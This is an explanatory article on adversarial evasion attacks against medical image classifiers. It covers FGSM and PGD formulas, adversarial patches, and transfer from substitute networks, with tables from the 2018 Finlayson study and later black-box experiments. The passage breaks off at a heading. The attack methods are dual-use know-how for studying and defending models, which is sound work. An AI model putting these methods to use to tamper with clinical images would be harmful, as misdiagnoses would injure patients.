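# Evasion attacks on clinical machine learning: skin-cancer classifiers, mortality models and the risk in practice

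## How a small change to an input can mislead a clinical model

An evasion attack is a deliberate change to an input that causes a machine-learning model to give a wrong output while it is in use. The attacker does not change the model. Researchers have tried such attacks on spam filters, malware scanners and road-sign detectors. They have also tried them on models meant for clinics and hospitals, in work that took shape in 2018.

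The clinical models that matter most here use either images or electronic health records (EHRs). A skin-cancer classifier takes a dermoscopy image (a magnified, specially lit photograph of a skin lesion) and estimates the probability that the lesion is melanoma, one of the deadliest skin cancers. An EHR holds a patient's measurements, diagnoses, treatments and notes. A mortality model uses data from it, such as heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results, to estimate the patient's risk of death.

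Both kinds of model learn from past cases. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its outputs fit the known answers on many examples. Developers usually then fix the parameters, so the model applies the same arithmetic to every new patient. Someone who can alter the photograph or the record before it reaches the model can therefore manipulate the result. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) stress in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that such a person needs no access to the running model or its host computers.

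Clinical models also go wrong in other ways. An ordinary error is a wrong answer to an input that nobody has tampered with. Noise, such as the grain from a camera sensor, alters an input at random. Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, so the model is damaged before it is used on any patient. A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted during training, that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output when a trigger pattern appears in the input.

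### From spam filters to neural networks

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces the earliest known evasion attacks to theoretical work of 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. One of those studies, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), treated filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The filter scores each feature of a message by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail, adds the scores, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Spammers had already learned to slip innocent words into their emails. Dalvi and colleagues worked out the spammer's best strategy. Each alteration has a cost and lowers the total by a known amount, so the spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of alterations that brings the total under the threshold,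 and makes no changes if that set costs more than a delivered message is worth. They assumed that the spammer knows every parameter of the filter, but conceded that this was unlikely in practice.

In 2013 two groups independently extended the idea to neural networks. One of them, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, coined the term "adversarial examples" for the altered inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). The calculated change that the attacker adds is called the adversarial perturbation. The group searched for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel within its allowed range. They found a change that was hard to see for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

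Two of their comparisons matter for the later work. The first compared calculated perturbations with random noise on images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Calculated perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, but the classifier still got about half of them right. The networks were therefore fragile only to changes in particular directions, which random noise almost never follows.

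The second comparison tested transfer, meaning whether a perturbation made against one model also misleads another. Szegedy and colleagues split the training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Transfer was partial and increased with the size of the perturbation. Perturbations made against a network trained on the first half misled a network trained on the second half on 5.9% of test images. Enlarging the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1 raised the figure to 43%, against 2.7% for random noise of that size.

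### The gradient and the fast gradient sign method

The search that Szegedy and colleagues used required a lot of computation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy replaced it with a single gradient-based step in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

A neural network is a long formula. Calculus gives the rate at which its result changes as each number that goes into it changes, and the list of these rates is the gradient. The training algorithm computes a loss, which grows as the model's answer departs from the correct one, takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, and nudges the parameters so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed, takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the *input*, and nudges the input so that the loss rises.

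The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this once:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ its correct answer, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $L$ the loss and $\nabla_x L$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any single input value. The sign function keeps the direction of each slope in the gradient and discards its size, so every pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$. The budget limits each pixel separately, so the attacker gains nothing by changing any pixel by less.

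A linear model shows why a small change can be so effective. Suppose a melanoma classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products to get a score $s$, and converts the score into a probability with the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, cropped their melanoma images to 224 by 224 pixels, a common size. With three colour values per pixel, each image has 150,528 input values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Let the mean absolute weight be 0.001, and take an image with a score of −1, or a 27% probability of melanoma.

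The attacker now moves every value by 0.01, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. (A change of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.) Each value adds on average only 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 to the score. But all the additions point the same way, and there are 150,528 of them:

$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 1.5$$

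The score rises from −1 to about 0.5 and the probability from 27% to 62%. If the clinic treats anything above 50% as suspected melanoma, the classification changes from not suspected to suspected.

If the signs are random instead, each value still moves by 0.01, but about half of the contributions are positive and half negative, so they nearly cancel. The remaining shift grows with the square root of the number of values. If the weights are all about the same size, the typical shift is 0.001 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.004, and the probability moves by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The calculated perturbation produces a shift almost 400 times as large as the random one, although both change every pixel by the same amount.

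Goodfellow and colleagues show that if each of $n$ inputs can change by up to $\varepsilon$, and the mean absolute weight is $m$, the score can shift by $\varepsilon m n$. The possible shift therefore grows with the size of the image, even though the budget per pixel stays the same. They tested the method on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With a budget of 0.25 per pixel, the error rate rose to 99%. That budget is large, but the digits stay legible because the images are nearly all black or white. The argument applies less strongly to a mortality model that uses a few dozen measurements, because there are fewer small contributions to add up. How fragile such a model is depends on how heavily it weighs each measurement.

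### Deep networks and projected gradient descent

In a linear model the weights are the same for every image, so the same perturbation, apart from its overall sign, is the most effective for all of them, and an attacker can find it exactly in a single step. In a deep network the effect of changing one pixel depends on the values of the others, so the gradient differs from image to image. The gradient also changes as the attacker alters the image, so the direction that was most harmful at the start of a step may not be the most harmful by the end.

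Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are still close enough to linear for the simple account to hold, since designers build them from nearly linear parts to make training easy. Their evidence was the success of the one-step attack: one deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The popular kinds of network are made up of many linear pieces joined at kinks, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested the linear account by counting the kinks along straight lines leading away from an image. If the account were strictly right, the image and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and the line in the FGSM direction crossed more kinks than a line in a random direction.

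This seems a fair refutation of the strict claim, but the arithmetic of many small contributions is still useful as a rough guide. The refutation also gives the attacker a good reason to take more than one step.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack of the field. The update from step $t$ to step $t+1$ is

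$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget, computes the gradient there, and moves every value by the step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ then pulls back any value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from the original image. The attacker computes the gradient at the new point and repeats the process.

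The step size $\alpha$ is how far a value moves in one step, and the budget $\varepsilon$ is how far it may end up from where it began. Twenty steps of 0.001 could move a pixel by 0.02, but with a budget of 0.01 the projection stops it at 0.01. The pixel's value can also reverse direction partway if its slope changes sign, which FGSM does not allow. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, give the usual range for $\alpha$ as from the budget divided by the number of steps up to just below the budget itself. Finlayson and colleagues define $\varepsilon$ as the maximum total change, but their printed formula uses it as the step size, where $\alpha$ stands here.

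Mądry and colleagues tested whether a better search could find much more damaging perturbations than PGD does by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar losses, so the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better. They did not rule out rare exceptions, and their images were handwritten digits and small photographs, not medical images. The conjecture has held up well enough that *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

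The same method serves the defence. Adversarial training means training a model on perturbed examples so that it resists them, and Mądry and colleagues wrote it as one problem nested in another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attack, which finds the perturbation $\delta$, within budget, that raises the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs. Their best networks kept an accuracy of more than 89% on digits under their strongest attacks, but only 46% on small photographs. Training on random noise protects a network far less than training on adversarial examples. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples, its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, while networks trained on random noise of the same size still failed on 86% to 90%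 of them.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

An attacker needs the model's parameters to compute these gradients directly, and an attack by someone who has them is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters and relies on either a substitute model or queries to the target. They can run FGSM or PGD on a substitute model of their own and hope that the altered inputs also mislead the target, or they can submit many altered inputs to the target and work out from its outputs which changes help.

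Authors draw the boundary between white-box and black-box attacks in different places. NIST keeps "black-box" for attackers with little or no knowledge of the system and calls intermediate cases grey-box, such as when the attacker knows the architecture (the layout of the network) but not the parameters. By that standard, the attacks that Finlayson and colleagues called black-box were grey-box, because they built their substitute models on the same architecture as their targets. White-box experiments assume that the attacker knows a great deal about the system, but NIST's main reason for running them anyway is that they test a system against the worst case.

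A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, while in an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do. This distinction disappears for a classifier that only separates melanoma from benign lesions, because there is only one possible wrong answer for each image.

Attacks differ more in what the attacker can change. PGD as described above alters every pixel of one digital image, so the attacker must get hold of that image before the model processes it. A universal perturbation is one fixed change that misleads a model on many inputs, so the attacker doesn't need a new calculation for each patient. An adversarial patch is a visible, localised pattern that misleads a model when placed in the image, and it could in principle be in front of the camera when someone takes the picture. A backdoor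 requires more than any of these from the attacker, who has to interfere during training and then also place the trigger in the input.

The budget, which limits how much an attacker may change an input, has to be defined differently for health records. Pixel values vary smoothly, so gradient methods apply to images directly. A diagnosis code is either in the record or not, so it cannot be changed by a small amount. A heart rate can vary smoothly, but only within the range possible for a living patient. NIST describes the same difficulty for network traffic and program files, where attacks designed for smoothly varying data produced inputs that could not exist.

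### Accuracy and AUROC

To measure how much an attack harms a model's performance, researchers compare its results on clean and altered inputs, usually by accuracy and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Accuracy is the share of cases the model gets right once a threshold has turned its scores into yes or no. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so it needs no threshold. If 10 of 100 patients die, there are 900 ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived. A mortality model that gives the higher risk to the patient who died in 765 of those pairs has an AUROC of 0.85. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect ranking, and 0 is perfectly reversed ranking.

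Accuracy and AUROC can differ widely, especially when one class is much larger than the other. Suppose 90 of 100 patients survive. A model that gives all 100 the same low risk predicts survival every time, so its accuracy is 90%. But its AUROC is only 0.5, because it cannot distinguish between patients and each tie counts as half. A model that ranks every patient correctly but puts all the risks above the threshold has an AUROC of 1 and an accuracy of 10%, because it predicts death for everyone.

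Finlayson and colleagues report a real case of the first sort. As a control for one of their attacks, they pasted pieces of ordinary X-rays into the chest images given to their classifier. Accuracy fell only from 94.9% to 92.1%, but AUROC fell from 0.937 to 0.539. The classifier had lost nearly all its ability to tell diseased lungs from healthy ones, which a reader who saw only the accuracy would miss.

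A successful evasion attack typically produces an AUROC near 0, which is stranger than one near 0.5. Noise that destroyed all the information in an image would leave the model guessing, with an AUROC of 0.5. To bring the AUROC near 0, the attacker has to push the scores of nearly all sick patients below those of nearly all healthy ones, which requires knowing which patients are sick. This is why both attack formulas include the correct answer $y$.

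## The 2018 attacks on melanoma, eye and chest X-ray classifiers

On 11 April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it had approved the first computer-vision system that could make a diagnosis without a clinician's input. The system looks for eye damage caused by diabetes. Later that month Finlayson and colleagues, four researchers at Harvard Medical School and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, posted a preprint reporting attacks on three classifiers, one for the same type of eye damage, one for melanoma and one for chest X-rays. They had trained the classifiers themselves, modelling them on well-known published systems, and did not attack any commercial product. They were concerned that doctors, insurers or drug companies might one day alter images for money.

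### Three classifiers trained on public images

The group chose these tasks because public data existed for each and they were among the most visible successes of deep learning in medicine. For the skin classifier, they downloaded dermoscopy images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration's online collection. They used only images of melanocytic lesions, which are growths of the skin's pigment cells, labelled benign (such as ordinary moles) or malignant (melanoma), so the classifier never had to recognise skin cancers that arise from other cells.

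The eye images were photographs of the retina from a public competition on the website Kaggle. Competitors had to grade the severity of diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. Finlayson and colleagues simplified the task to deciding whether a patient had retinopathy of grade 2 or worse, the level at which a patient should see a specialist.

The X-rays came from a public collection, ChestX-Ray14, and the task was to detect pneumothorax, a condition in which air leaks into the space around the lung and can make it collapse. The comparison images were X-rays labelled "no finding", excluding those from any patient who had received both labels at different times. This comparison made the task easier than it would be in a hospital, where many patients without a pneumothorax have some other chest disease.

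The researchers split each collection at random, holding out about 12% of the eye images and 15% of the chest and skin images for testing. For eyes and chests, they kept all of a patient's images on the same side of the split, because a network might otherwise do well on the test by recognising a patient's anatomy. The preprint does not mention this precaution for the skin images. The notes to the released code, *adversarial medicine*, describe a split by patient for all three tasks, but in a ratio of about 80 to 20, which does not match the preprint. The mismatch hardly matters for an attack that reduces accuracy to zero, but anyone trying to reproduce the results on clean images would want to know which split the researchers used.

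All three classifiers were ResNet-50 networks, a standard design with fifty layers. The researchers took a network already trained to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and fine-tuned it by continuing its training on the medical images. Most published medical classifiers of the time relied on fine-tuning. To add training data, the researchers also used altered copies of the images. They rotated and mirrored the X-rays, and they turned the skin and eye images to any angle, flipped them, and blended them in pairs. They made no special effort to find the best training settings, because the first ones they tried gave respectable results.

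On clean test images the skin classifier had an accuracy of 87.6% and an AUROC of 0.858, the lowest of the three. The clinical value of these figures is doubtful. According to the notes to *adversarial medicine*, there are "some big problems in these datasets", so the data can be trusted only for proofs of concept and the models should not be used for any medical purpose. The notes do not explain the problems. Such problems weaken the claim that the classifiers represented state-of-the-art systems more than they weaken the results of the attacks, because an attack can reverse a classifier's answers whether or not the labels were good.

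### How the researchers ran the attacks

The faint, image-wide attack used PGD, with 20 steps and a perturbation budget of 0.02. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget is about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

The preprint gives no separate step size. The researchers ran the attack with CleverHans, a free software library in which the budget and the step size are separate settings. Its PGD routine uses a default step of 0.01, but the researchers may have set a different one. The omission probably doesn't matter, because any step of 0.001 or more lets a pixel change by the full 0.02 in 20 steps.

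The researchers ran PGD in two ways. In the white-box attack, they computed the gradients on the classifier under attack (the victim). In the attack they called black-box, they trained a second network with the same architecture, computed the perturbations on that substitute, and gave the altered images to the victim.

The other attack used an adversarial patch, which the attacker calculates once for use on many images. The researchers trained each patch by solving

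$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{X,L,T}\Big[\log P\big(\hat{y} \mid A(p, X, L, T)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the patch, $X$ is an image from the training set, $L$ is a location in that image, and $T$ is a rotation and a change of scale. The operation $A$ pastes the transformed patch onto the image at that location. $P$ is the probability that the classifier then gives to $\hat{y}$, the answer the attacker wants, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, locations and transformations.

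Such training typically starts from an arbitrary patch. The computer pastes it onto a batch of training images at random places and angles, and measures the average logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the wanted answer. It then uses the gradient with respect to the patch's pixels to recolour them so that this average rises, and repeats with new images and placements. The logarithm makes the training concentrate on images where the patch fails. An image on which the wanted answer gets a probability of 1% counts as −4.6 in the average, while one on which it gets 99% counts as −0.01, so improving the first can raise the average far more.

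The random placements and the variety of images keep the patch from depending on one exact position or on the details of one patient. This makes it a kind of universal perturbation, confined to one area. The patch is limited in size, but not in how far its pixels may differ from the original image. The researchers applied their patches with a scaling factor of 0.4. The preprint does not define this factor, but if it means the patch's width as a share of the image's width, a square patch would cover 16% of the image.

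A patch that large might mislead a classifier without any calculation, by hiding the lesion or by adding features of another diagnosis. Finlayson and colleagues therefore ran a control with patches made from natural images. To make the control strong, they cut the patches from the images to which the classifier gave the highest probability of the target class. To test whether a melanoma could pass as benign, for example, they used a patch from a mole that the classifier had rated as very likely benign. They pasted the natural patches at the same scale and with random rotations.

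### The results on all three tasks

In the table, "transferred" marks the attacks that the researchers calculated on a substitute network.

| Test images | Skin: accuracy | Skin: AUROC | Eye: accuracy | Eye: AUROC | Chest: accuracy | Chest: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.6% | 0.858 | 91.0% | 0.910 | 94.9% | 0.937 |
| PGD, white-box | 0.00% | 0.000 | 0.00% | 0.000 | 0.00% | 0.000 |
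| PGD, transferred | 37.9% | 0.071 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 15.1% | 0.014 |
| Natural patch (control) | 67.5% | 0.482 | 78.5% | 0.828 | 92.1% | 0.539 |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.00% | 0.000 | 0.3% | 0.000 | 0.00% | 0.000 |
| Adversarial patch, transferred | 1.37% | 0.000 | 3.9% | 0.000 | 9.7% | 0.004 |

White-box PGD reduced every classifier's accuracy to zero, so the researchers must have supplied the attack with the true diagnoses. Without them, the PGD routine in CleverHans moves each image away from the classifier's own prediction, which would tend to move misclassified images towards the right answer. The skin classifier got 12.4% of the clean images wrong, so an attack of that kind could have left it with an accuracy of up to 12.4%. The table therefore measures how often an attacker who already knows the diagnosis can make the classifier miss it.

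Accuracy also combines two aims that an attacker would treat separately, making a benign mole look malignant and making a melanoma look benign. When accuracy is zero, the distinction doesn't matter because both succeed every time. It does matter for transferred PGD on skin images, which left accuracy at 37.9% but AUROC at only 0.071.

Together, these two numbers show that the attack worked much better on one class than on the other. Any melanoma still classified as malignant scores higher than any benign mole still classified as benign, so every such pair is correctly ranked. The AUROC therefore cannot be lower than the share of melanomas still classified correctly multiplied by the share of benign moles still classified correctly. If both shares were 37.9%, their product would be 0.144, about twice the reported AUROC of 0.071. So one share must be higher than 37.9% and the other at most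 about 19%.

With equal numbers of each class, for instance, the classifier might still be right about 5 of 50 melanomas and 33 of 50 benign moles, an accuracy of 38%. Those answers guarantee that at least 5 × 33 = 165 of the 2,500 pairs of a melanoma and a benign mole are ranked correctly. That is 6.6%, which is below the reported AUROC and therefore consistent with it. The preprint gives no figures by class, so readers can't tell whether the classifier remained more accurate on melanomas or on benign moles. Accuracy on benign moles matters to someone who wants unnecessary surgery approved, while accuracy on melanomas matters to a patient who has one.

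Reversing every score would raise the AUROC from 0.071 to 0.929, better than the 0.858 the classifier achieved on clean images, because the attack pushed each score up or down depending on the true diagnosis.

The transferred patch reduced accuracy on skin images to 1.37%, far lower than transferred PGD did. It was also somewhat more effective than PGD on chest images, but slightly less effective on eye images. Finlayson and colleagues don't explain these differences. One plausible reason is that PGD fits its perturbation to one image and one network, so some of the features it exploits may be specific to the substitute network. A patch has to work across the whole training set and in many positions, which favours features that other networks also respond to. It can also change the pixels it covers by any amount.

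A patch trained to produce the answer "malignant" makes the classifier right about every real melanoma, so to reach an accuracy of zero on a test set with both diagnoses, the researchers must have trained one patch for each answer and pasted onto each image whichever one produced the wrong answer. The preprint does not state this explicitly. Somebody who fixed one patch in front of a camera would get the same answer for every patient, and the classifier's accuracy would equal the share of patients for whom that answer was true. This would suit an attacker who wanted every mole classified as malignant, but it is a different result from the one in the table.

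The natural patches show how much of the damage came from optimisation. On skin images, covering part of the image with a piece of a different lesion lowered accuracy to 67.5%, about 20 points below the clean figure, and AUROC to 0.482, so the classifier ranked lesions no better than chance. The optimised patch reduced accuracy to zero. The eye classifier was much less sensitive to natural patches and kept an AUROC of 0.828. Only the optimised patches reversed the classifiers' rankings, but a large patch can do harm without optimisation, and a comparison with clean images alone would have overstated the effect of optimisation.

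The preprint also reports an average confidence for each test, apparently the probability that the classifier gives to the answer it chooses. Under white-box PGD this was 100.0% on all three tasks. Under transferred PGD the skin classifier's average confidence was 92.0%, against 94.1% on clean images, while the eye classifier's rose slightly, from 90.4% to 90.9%. A clinic that sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor would probably let most of these altered images through. The natural patches lowered the skin classifier's confidence to 85.6%, so that rule would have been a little more useful against the patches than against PGD.

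The preprint prints the classifier's probabilities for six chest X-rays, which show how far the attacks moved its output past the decision threshold. On one X-ray of a patient without a pneumothorax, the classifier put the probability of disease at 8.4%. The logistic function gives this probability for a score $s$ of about −2.4, and any score above 0 changes the classification. White-box PGD moved the score to about +28, a shift of almost 31, which is roughly 13 times the shift needed to change the classification. The perturbation calculated on the substitute moved the score to +6, or a probability of 99.8%.

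In all six example X-rays, the transferred attack kept between about a quarter and a half of the white-box shift, which was still enough to change the answer. In the full test, the transferred attack failed on 15.1% of the X-rays. The examples suggest that transfer worked so well here because the white-box shift was far larger than necessary, so the attack could lose most of its effect between networks and still succeed. They also suggest that a budget smaller than 0.02 might have sufficed in the white-box case. The researchers report only one budget, so their results don't show how quickly accuracy fell as the perturbation grew.

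### How much the attacker knew

Finlayson and colleagues call both the white-box and the black-box attacks "highly successful" in the preprint's abstract. The success of the black-box attacks depends on how much the substitute network had in common with the victim. Both had the ResNet-50 architecture, and according to the preprint, the group built its networks by fine-tuning from ImageNet. Neither the preprint nor the notes to *adversarial medicine* mention separate training images for the substitute. If it was trained on the same images as the victim, the attacker lacked only the victim's exact parameters.

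The researchers argued that this was realistic because nearly all the most successful medical image classifiers of the time were made by fine-tuning one of a small set of ImageNet networks. An attacker guessing the architecture would have few candidates to try. Often the attacker would not need to guess, because developers would have to publish the architecture to satisfy reviewers and regulators.

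That supports the assumption of a shared architecture and perhaps a shared starting point, but it does much less to support the assumption of shared training data. A company that sells a classifier may well have trained it on private images from its own hospital partners, with different cameras and different patients, and the experiment does not show how well a perturbation would transfer to such a model. The notes to *adversarial medicine* add that the results on Inception, another standard architecture, were almost identical to those on ResNet-50, though the preprint omits them. This suggests that ResNet-50 was not an unusually weak choice. But the notes do not say that perturbations calculated on one architecture misled the other, which is what would matter to an outside attacker. Later experiments gave the attacker less knowledge and less access than this one.

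Finlayson and colleagues also did not try adversarial training or any other defence on the models they attacked, though arguably no good one was available. They reported that, as of March 2018, state-of-the-art defences for ImageNet classifiers kept an accuracy of only 27.9% under white-box PGD and 46.7% under black-box PGD. Defences that make a network more robust also tend to reduce its accuracy somewhat on clean images, and they pointed out that in medicine this means missing true diagnoses to guard against an attack that may never come. They thought defences designed for medicine might do better because medical images are so standardised, and they proposed keeping a digital fingerprint of each image from the moment of capture.

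They argued that the same standardisation helps the attacker. A patch meant for a self-driving car has to work in changing light and from changing angles, while clinics take most medical images from fixed positions with controlled exposure. They therefore suggested that a patch could become a physical part of the equipment, for example on a lens. This is an extrapolation, because they pasted their patches into digital files, with no printing, lens or lighting in between, and the preprint reports no test with a camera.

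The experiment also could not establish their broader claim that medicine may be "uniquely susceptible" to adversarial attacks, because it included no non-medical classifier for comparison. They base that claim on their account of how healthcare works, including the money involved, the old software and the many people who handle an image. The experiment itself shows only that ordinary medical classifiers fail under standard attacks much as other image classifiers do.

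The group called the PGD attack "human-imperceptible" and, when describing the results, "minimally visible". They based this on looking at the images. They did not test whether doctors could tell altered images from clean ones, or whether doctors would still reach the right diagnosis. Readers can judge a few printed examples, but these are usually small and shown beside the perturbation, unlike images on a radiologist's screen. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) later tested adversarial medical images on both human readers and a model.

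### The benign mole in *Science*

Many readers know the experiment through one picture in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article published in *Science* on 22 March 2019. The article has a legal slant that the preprint lacked; two of the new co-authors worked at Harvard Law School. It reports no new attack on an image classifier and refers to the preprint for the details, so the experiment dates from 2018.

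The left panel of the figure shows a dermoscopy image of a benign mole, which the network classifies correctly with more than 99% confidence. The middle panel shows the perturbation, which looks like coloured static. The right panel shows the sum of the two, which looks like the same mole to the eye, but the network classifies it as malignant with 100% confidence.

The 100% figure is a rounded output, and it doesn't measure anything about the patient or how reliable the network usually is. For the chest X-ray described earlier, white-box PGD reduced the probability of the correct answer to about five in ten trillion, which rounds to zero. The skin network classified 87.6% of clean images correctly, but it could still reach such extremes because its training rewarded it for separating the classes widely, and PGD pushes the score as far as it can within the perturbation budget.

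The label "+ 0.04 ×" in the figure means that the displayed noise is multiplied by 0.04 before it is added to the photograph. The preprint lists a perturbation budget of 0.02 for its PGD attacks. If the noise runs from −1 to 1 and the pixels from 0 to 1, a factor of 0.04 allows a change of about ten brightness steps out of 255, while 0.02 allows about five. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues do not explain the difference, and the notes to the released code do not include a value that would resolve it. Anyone who cites the size of the perturbation should therefore say whether the number comes from the figure or the preprint.

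A lower part of the same figure shows other ways of changing a model's output: rotating the photograph of a mole, replacing words in a clinical note with synonyms, and leaving out a billing code. These are illustrations that draw on other publications, not results of the experiment. The note, for instance, is the input to an opioid-risk algorithm that the article describes as hypothetical. The preprint reports no attack by rotation, and its skin classifier was trained on images turned to every angle, which may have made it less sensitive to rotation than other networks are.

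Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues stress that noise like that in the mole picture would almost never arise by accident. To them, the example shows that a model which works well on ordinary images can still be deliberately manipulated, not that the classifier is inaccurate or unreliable in ordinary use. This is a fair reading of the PGD results, but it fits the control less well, because pasting in a piece of an ordinary photograph, with no calculated noise, was enough to reduce the skin classifier's AUROC to chance.

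## Attacking image classifiers with less knowledge and less access

In the 2018 black-box attacks on medical images, the attacker's substitute network had the same architecture as the victim, the same ImageNet starting point and probably the same training images. An outsider attacking a commercial product may have none of these. If they also cannot reach the digital file, they would have to interfere with the camera, the lighting or the skin itself. Later experiments removed these advantages, usually one or two at a time, and some removals weakened the attacks far more than others.

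### Substitute networks that differ from the target

In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) measured how much each mismatch between the attacker's model and the target weakens an attack. Their attacker cannot query the target and can run FGSM or PGD only on a substitute model. Two of the three tasks used the same public collections of retina photographs and chest X-rays as the 2018 preprint, and the third was to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using small patches of tissue. They tested no skin images, so the results bear on melanoma classifiers only by analogy.

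For each task the group split the development images into two equal halves, keeping each patient's images in the same half. They trained networks of two architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, some starting from ImageNet weights and others from random ones. The perturbation budget was 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps. They compared altered and original images side by side and chose the largest budget that still seemed subtle on all three kinds of image.

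As a control, they shuffled the pixel changes at random within each image, which keeps their sizes but destroys their pattern. On retina photographs, the AUROC was 0.85 with the shuffled changes and 0.86 on clean images. The table gives the AUROC averaged over both attacks and both architectures.

| Starting weights of both networks | What the substitute shares with the target | Eye | Chest | Tissue |
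|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | Architecture and training images | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| ImageNet | Training images only | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Random | No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random | Architecture and training images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Random | Training images only | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random | Architecture only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
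| Random | Neither | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

The second row matches the likely conditions of the 2018 preprint. When both the target and the substitute were pretrained, the attack again reversed the eye ranking completely. Without pretraining, the same attack left the ranking slightly worse than chance. With pretraining, the attack still lowered the eye AUROC to 0.24 even when the attacker guessed the wrong architecture. But if only the target had started from ImageNet weights, an attack from a randomly initialized substitute of the same architecture lowered the eye AUROC from 0.94 only to 0.80. Attackers can easily avoid this mismatch, because most developers of medical classifiers use ImageNet weights.

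Bortsova and colleagues offer two explanations. Networks that start from the same weights may end up with similar weights, and networks first trained on everyday photographs may keep some of the same features. The second explanation must account for part of the effect, because Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 have different architectures and can't share starting weights.

It also fits another pattern in the results. Pretraining improved performance on clean images most for eyes, a little for chests and not at all for tissue. Its effect on attack transfer followed the same order, and on tissue it reduced transfer. This is suggestive, but it rests on three tasks, and in a further test with small training sets, pretraining increased transfer on tissue too.

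The training images also matter. When the substitute was trained on the other half of the retina photographs, the attack lowered the target's AUROC to 0.56 instead of 0.44, so it weakened about as much as it did with the wrong architecture. When the substitute had only half as many photographs to learn from, the AUROC fell only to 0.75. With both the wrong architecture and this smaller training set, the attack barely worked, lowering the AUROC from 0.86 on clean images to 0.80. Both halves came from one collection, so these figures may well overstate how effective the attack would be against a target trained on a company's private images.

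A small private dataset gives much less protection if the developer starts from ImageNet weights. In one test, the target was trained on only 3,906 retina photographs and the substitute on about 39,000 others. With pretraining and a shared architecture, the attack lowered the target's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.13. In the same test on chest X-rays, the target's AUROC fell only from 0.69 to 0.58. Retina classifiers trained from random weights were almost unaffected, but their clean AUROC was 0.61, too low to be useful.

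The group did not test the case closest to a commercial product, a pretrained network with a large private training set. The eye results suggest that such a product would be vulnerable, but the tissue results suggest that it would be fairly safe, so any general figure for transfer to "medical AI" is hard to justify. Ma and colleagues had concluded from white-box tests that medical classifiers are easier to attack than classifiers of everyday photographs. Bortsova and colleagues question this because, in the black-box tests, the changes to the images became visible before the attacks became very effective.

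The group advises developers of security-critical systems to disclose less about the design, rely less on public data and consider skipping pretraining. Without pretraining, the eye classifier's AUROC would have been 0.08 lower, even if no one ever attacked it. That seems a poor trade for most clinics, and the group recommends skipping pretraining only where performance does not suffer significantly.

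### One perturbation for many skin images

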